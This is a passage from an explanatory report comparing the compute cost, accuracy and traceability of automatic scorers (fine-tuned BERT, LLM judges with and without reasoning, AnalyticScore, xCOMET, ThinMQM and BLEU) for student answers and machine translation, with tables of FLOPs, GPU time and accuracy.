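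Here the more readable format also cost less to run. In another test, Zhan and colleagues let QwQ choose the score itself after listing the errors, instead of calculating it with the formula. This cost significantly more and lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.3 to 68.1. Once a model has listed the errors, a traceable score is the cheapest kind to produce, because adding up the penalties takes almost no computing power.

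Reasoning takes less compute when a judge only has to choose the better of two replies. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of improving Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. Letting the model reason raised its average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times the FLOPs. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took 8.16 times the FLOPs, because the model had to read all seven for every judgment.

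| Type of task | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Relative FLOPs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.47 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.87 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.50 |
| Maths and code | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.45 |

On safety, a written rubric did better than reasoning, with an accuracy of 95.3 for 1.26 times the FLOPs. Explicit criteria may help a judge while using less compute than reasoning when it has to apply a fixed policy, as it arguably does when marking an exam.

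Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, measured token use and also found that reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse. Their program decides for each case whether the judge should reason, while keeping average token use within a limit. If a plain judgment uses 1 unit and a reasoned one uses 5, an average limit of 2 units allows reasoning in a quarter of cases. This would be awkward in an exam, because two students' similar answers could be graded by different procedures.

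### Explanations made afterwards

Explaining a black-box score usually requires running the scorer many more times. The table gives the number of runs for a 50-word text. The sample of 1,000 copies is an assumption, and developers can use fewer copies if they accept less exact attributions.

| Method | Runs of the scorer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 1, the run that produced the score |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50, each with an extra pass to compute gradients |
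| Occlusion, one word at a time | 51 |
| LIME or SHAP with 1,000 altered copies | 1,001 |

At the speeds measured on the RTX 3090, the 1,024 runs needed for exact Shapley values on the ten-word sentence about Serbian troops would take about 102 seconds with the large xCOMET and 7 seconds with xCOMET-lite. Using whole sentences as the units instead of words requires far fewer runs, since a five-sentence passage has only 32 combinations.

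A thousand runs is far more than AnalyticScore's 45 to 105 calls, but a testing company can put them off until a student asks for an explanation. If 2% of students ask, the average is 20 extra runs per answer, and each run of a network like BERT costs much less than an LLM call. AnalyticScore can't postpone its labelling, because it computes the grade from the labels. A company could grade everyone with BERT and use AnalyticScore only for appeals, but the student would get a second opinion instead of an explanation of the original grade.

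### Accuracy, cost and traceability together

The table shows these costs alongside accuracy. For ASAP-SAS, accuracy is the average QWK. For WMT 2024, it is the average (in per cent) of system-level and segment-level accuracy that Zhan and colleagues calculated for three language pairs. GPU time is for an A100. "Not reported" means that the studies used for that row give no figure.

| Scorer | Test | Accuracy | Cost of one score | Traceable? |
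|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | ASAP-SAS | 0.75 | 1 run; time not reported | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to grade | ASAP-SAS | 0.76 | 1 run; time not reported | No |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | ASAP-SAS | 0.63 | 1 call; price not reported | No |
| AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini | ASAP-SAS | 0.72 | 45–105 calls; price not reported | From labels to grade |
| AnalyticScore with distilled Llama | ASAP-SAS | 0.71 | 45–105 calls; time not reported | From labels to grade |
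| BLEU | WMT 2024 | 58.9 | Not reported, but needs no neural network | Yes, to word matches |
| xCOMET | WMT 2024 | 71.9 | 0.044 GPU-seconds (10.7B version) | Only the part computed from errors |
| xCOMET-lite | WMT 2024 | Not reported | 0.006 GPU-seconds | No |
| QwQ 32B, listing errors | WMT 2024 | 68.3 | 2.9 GPU-seconds | From errors to score |
| ThinMQM 32B | WMT 2024 | 72.2 | 0.16 GPU-seconds | From errors to score, if its arithmetic is right |

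The GPU times come from two studies that used different texts and software, so only large differences are meaningful. The accuracy figures also depend on the test year. BLEU was far behind the learned metrics on the 2024 test, but in 2025 Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU scored higher than COMET-22 (0.657 against 0.624, averaged over both levels).

ThinMQM computes a translation score from the errors it lists, and it can match xCOMET's accuracy using roughly four times the GPU time. Zhan and colleagues measured how well its scores agree with people's but report no such figure for the listed errors, so a score may be calculated correctly from a wrong list.

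The missing running times matter more for student answers. The distilled labeller and the fine-tuned Llama grader are the same size, so running both on the same GPU would show how much longer the traceable grade takes. Kim and colleagues have published their code, and the test would need no new human grades.
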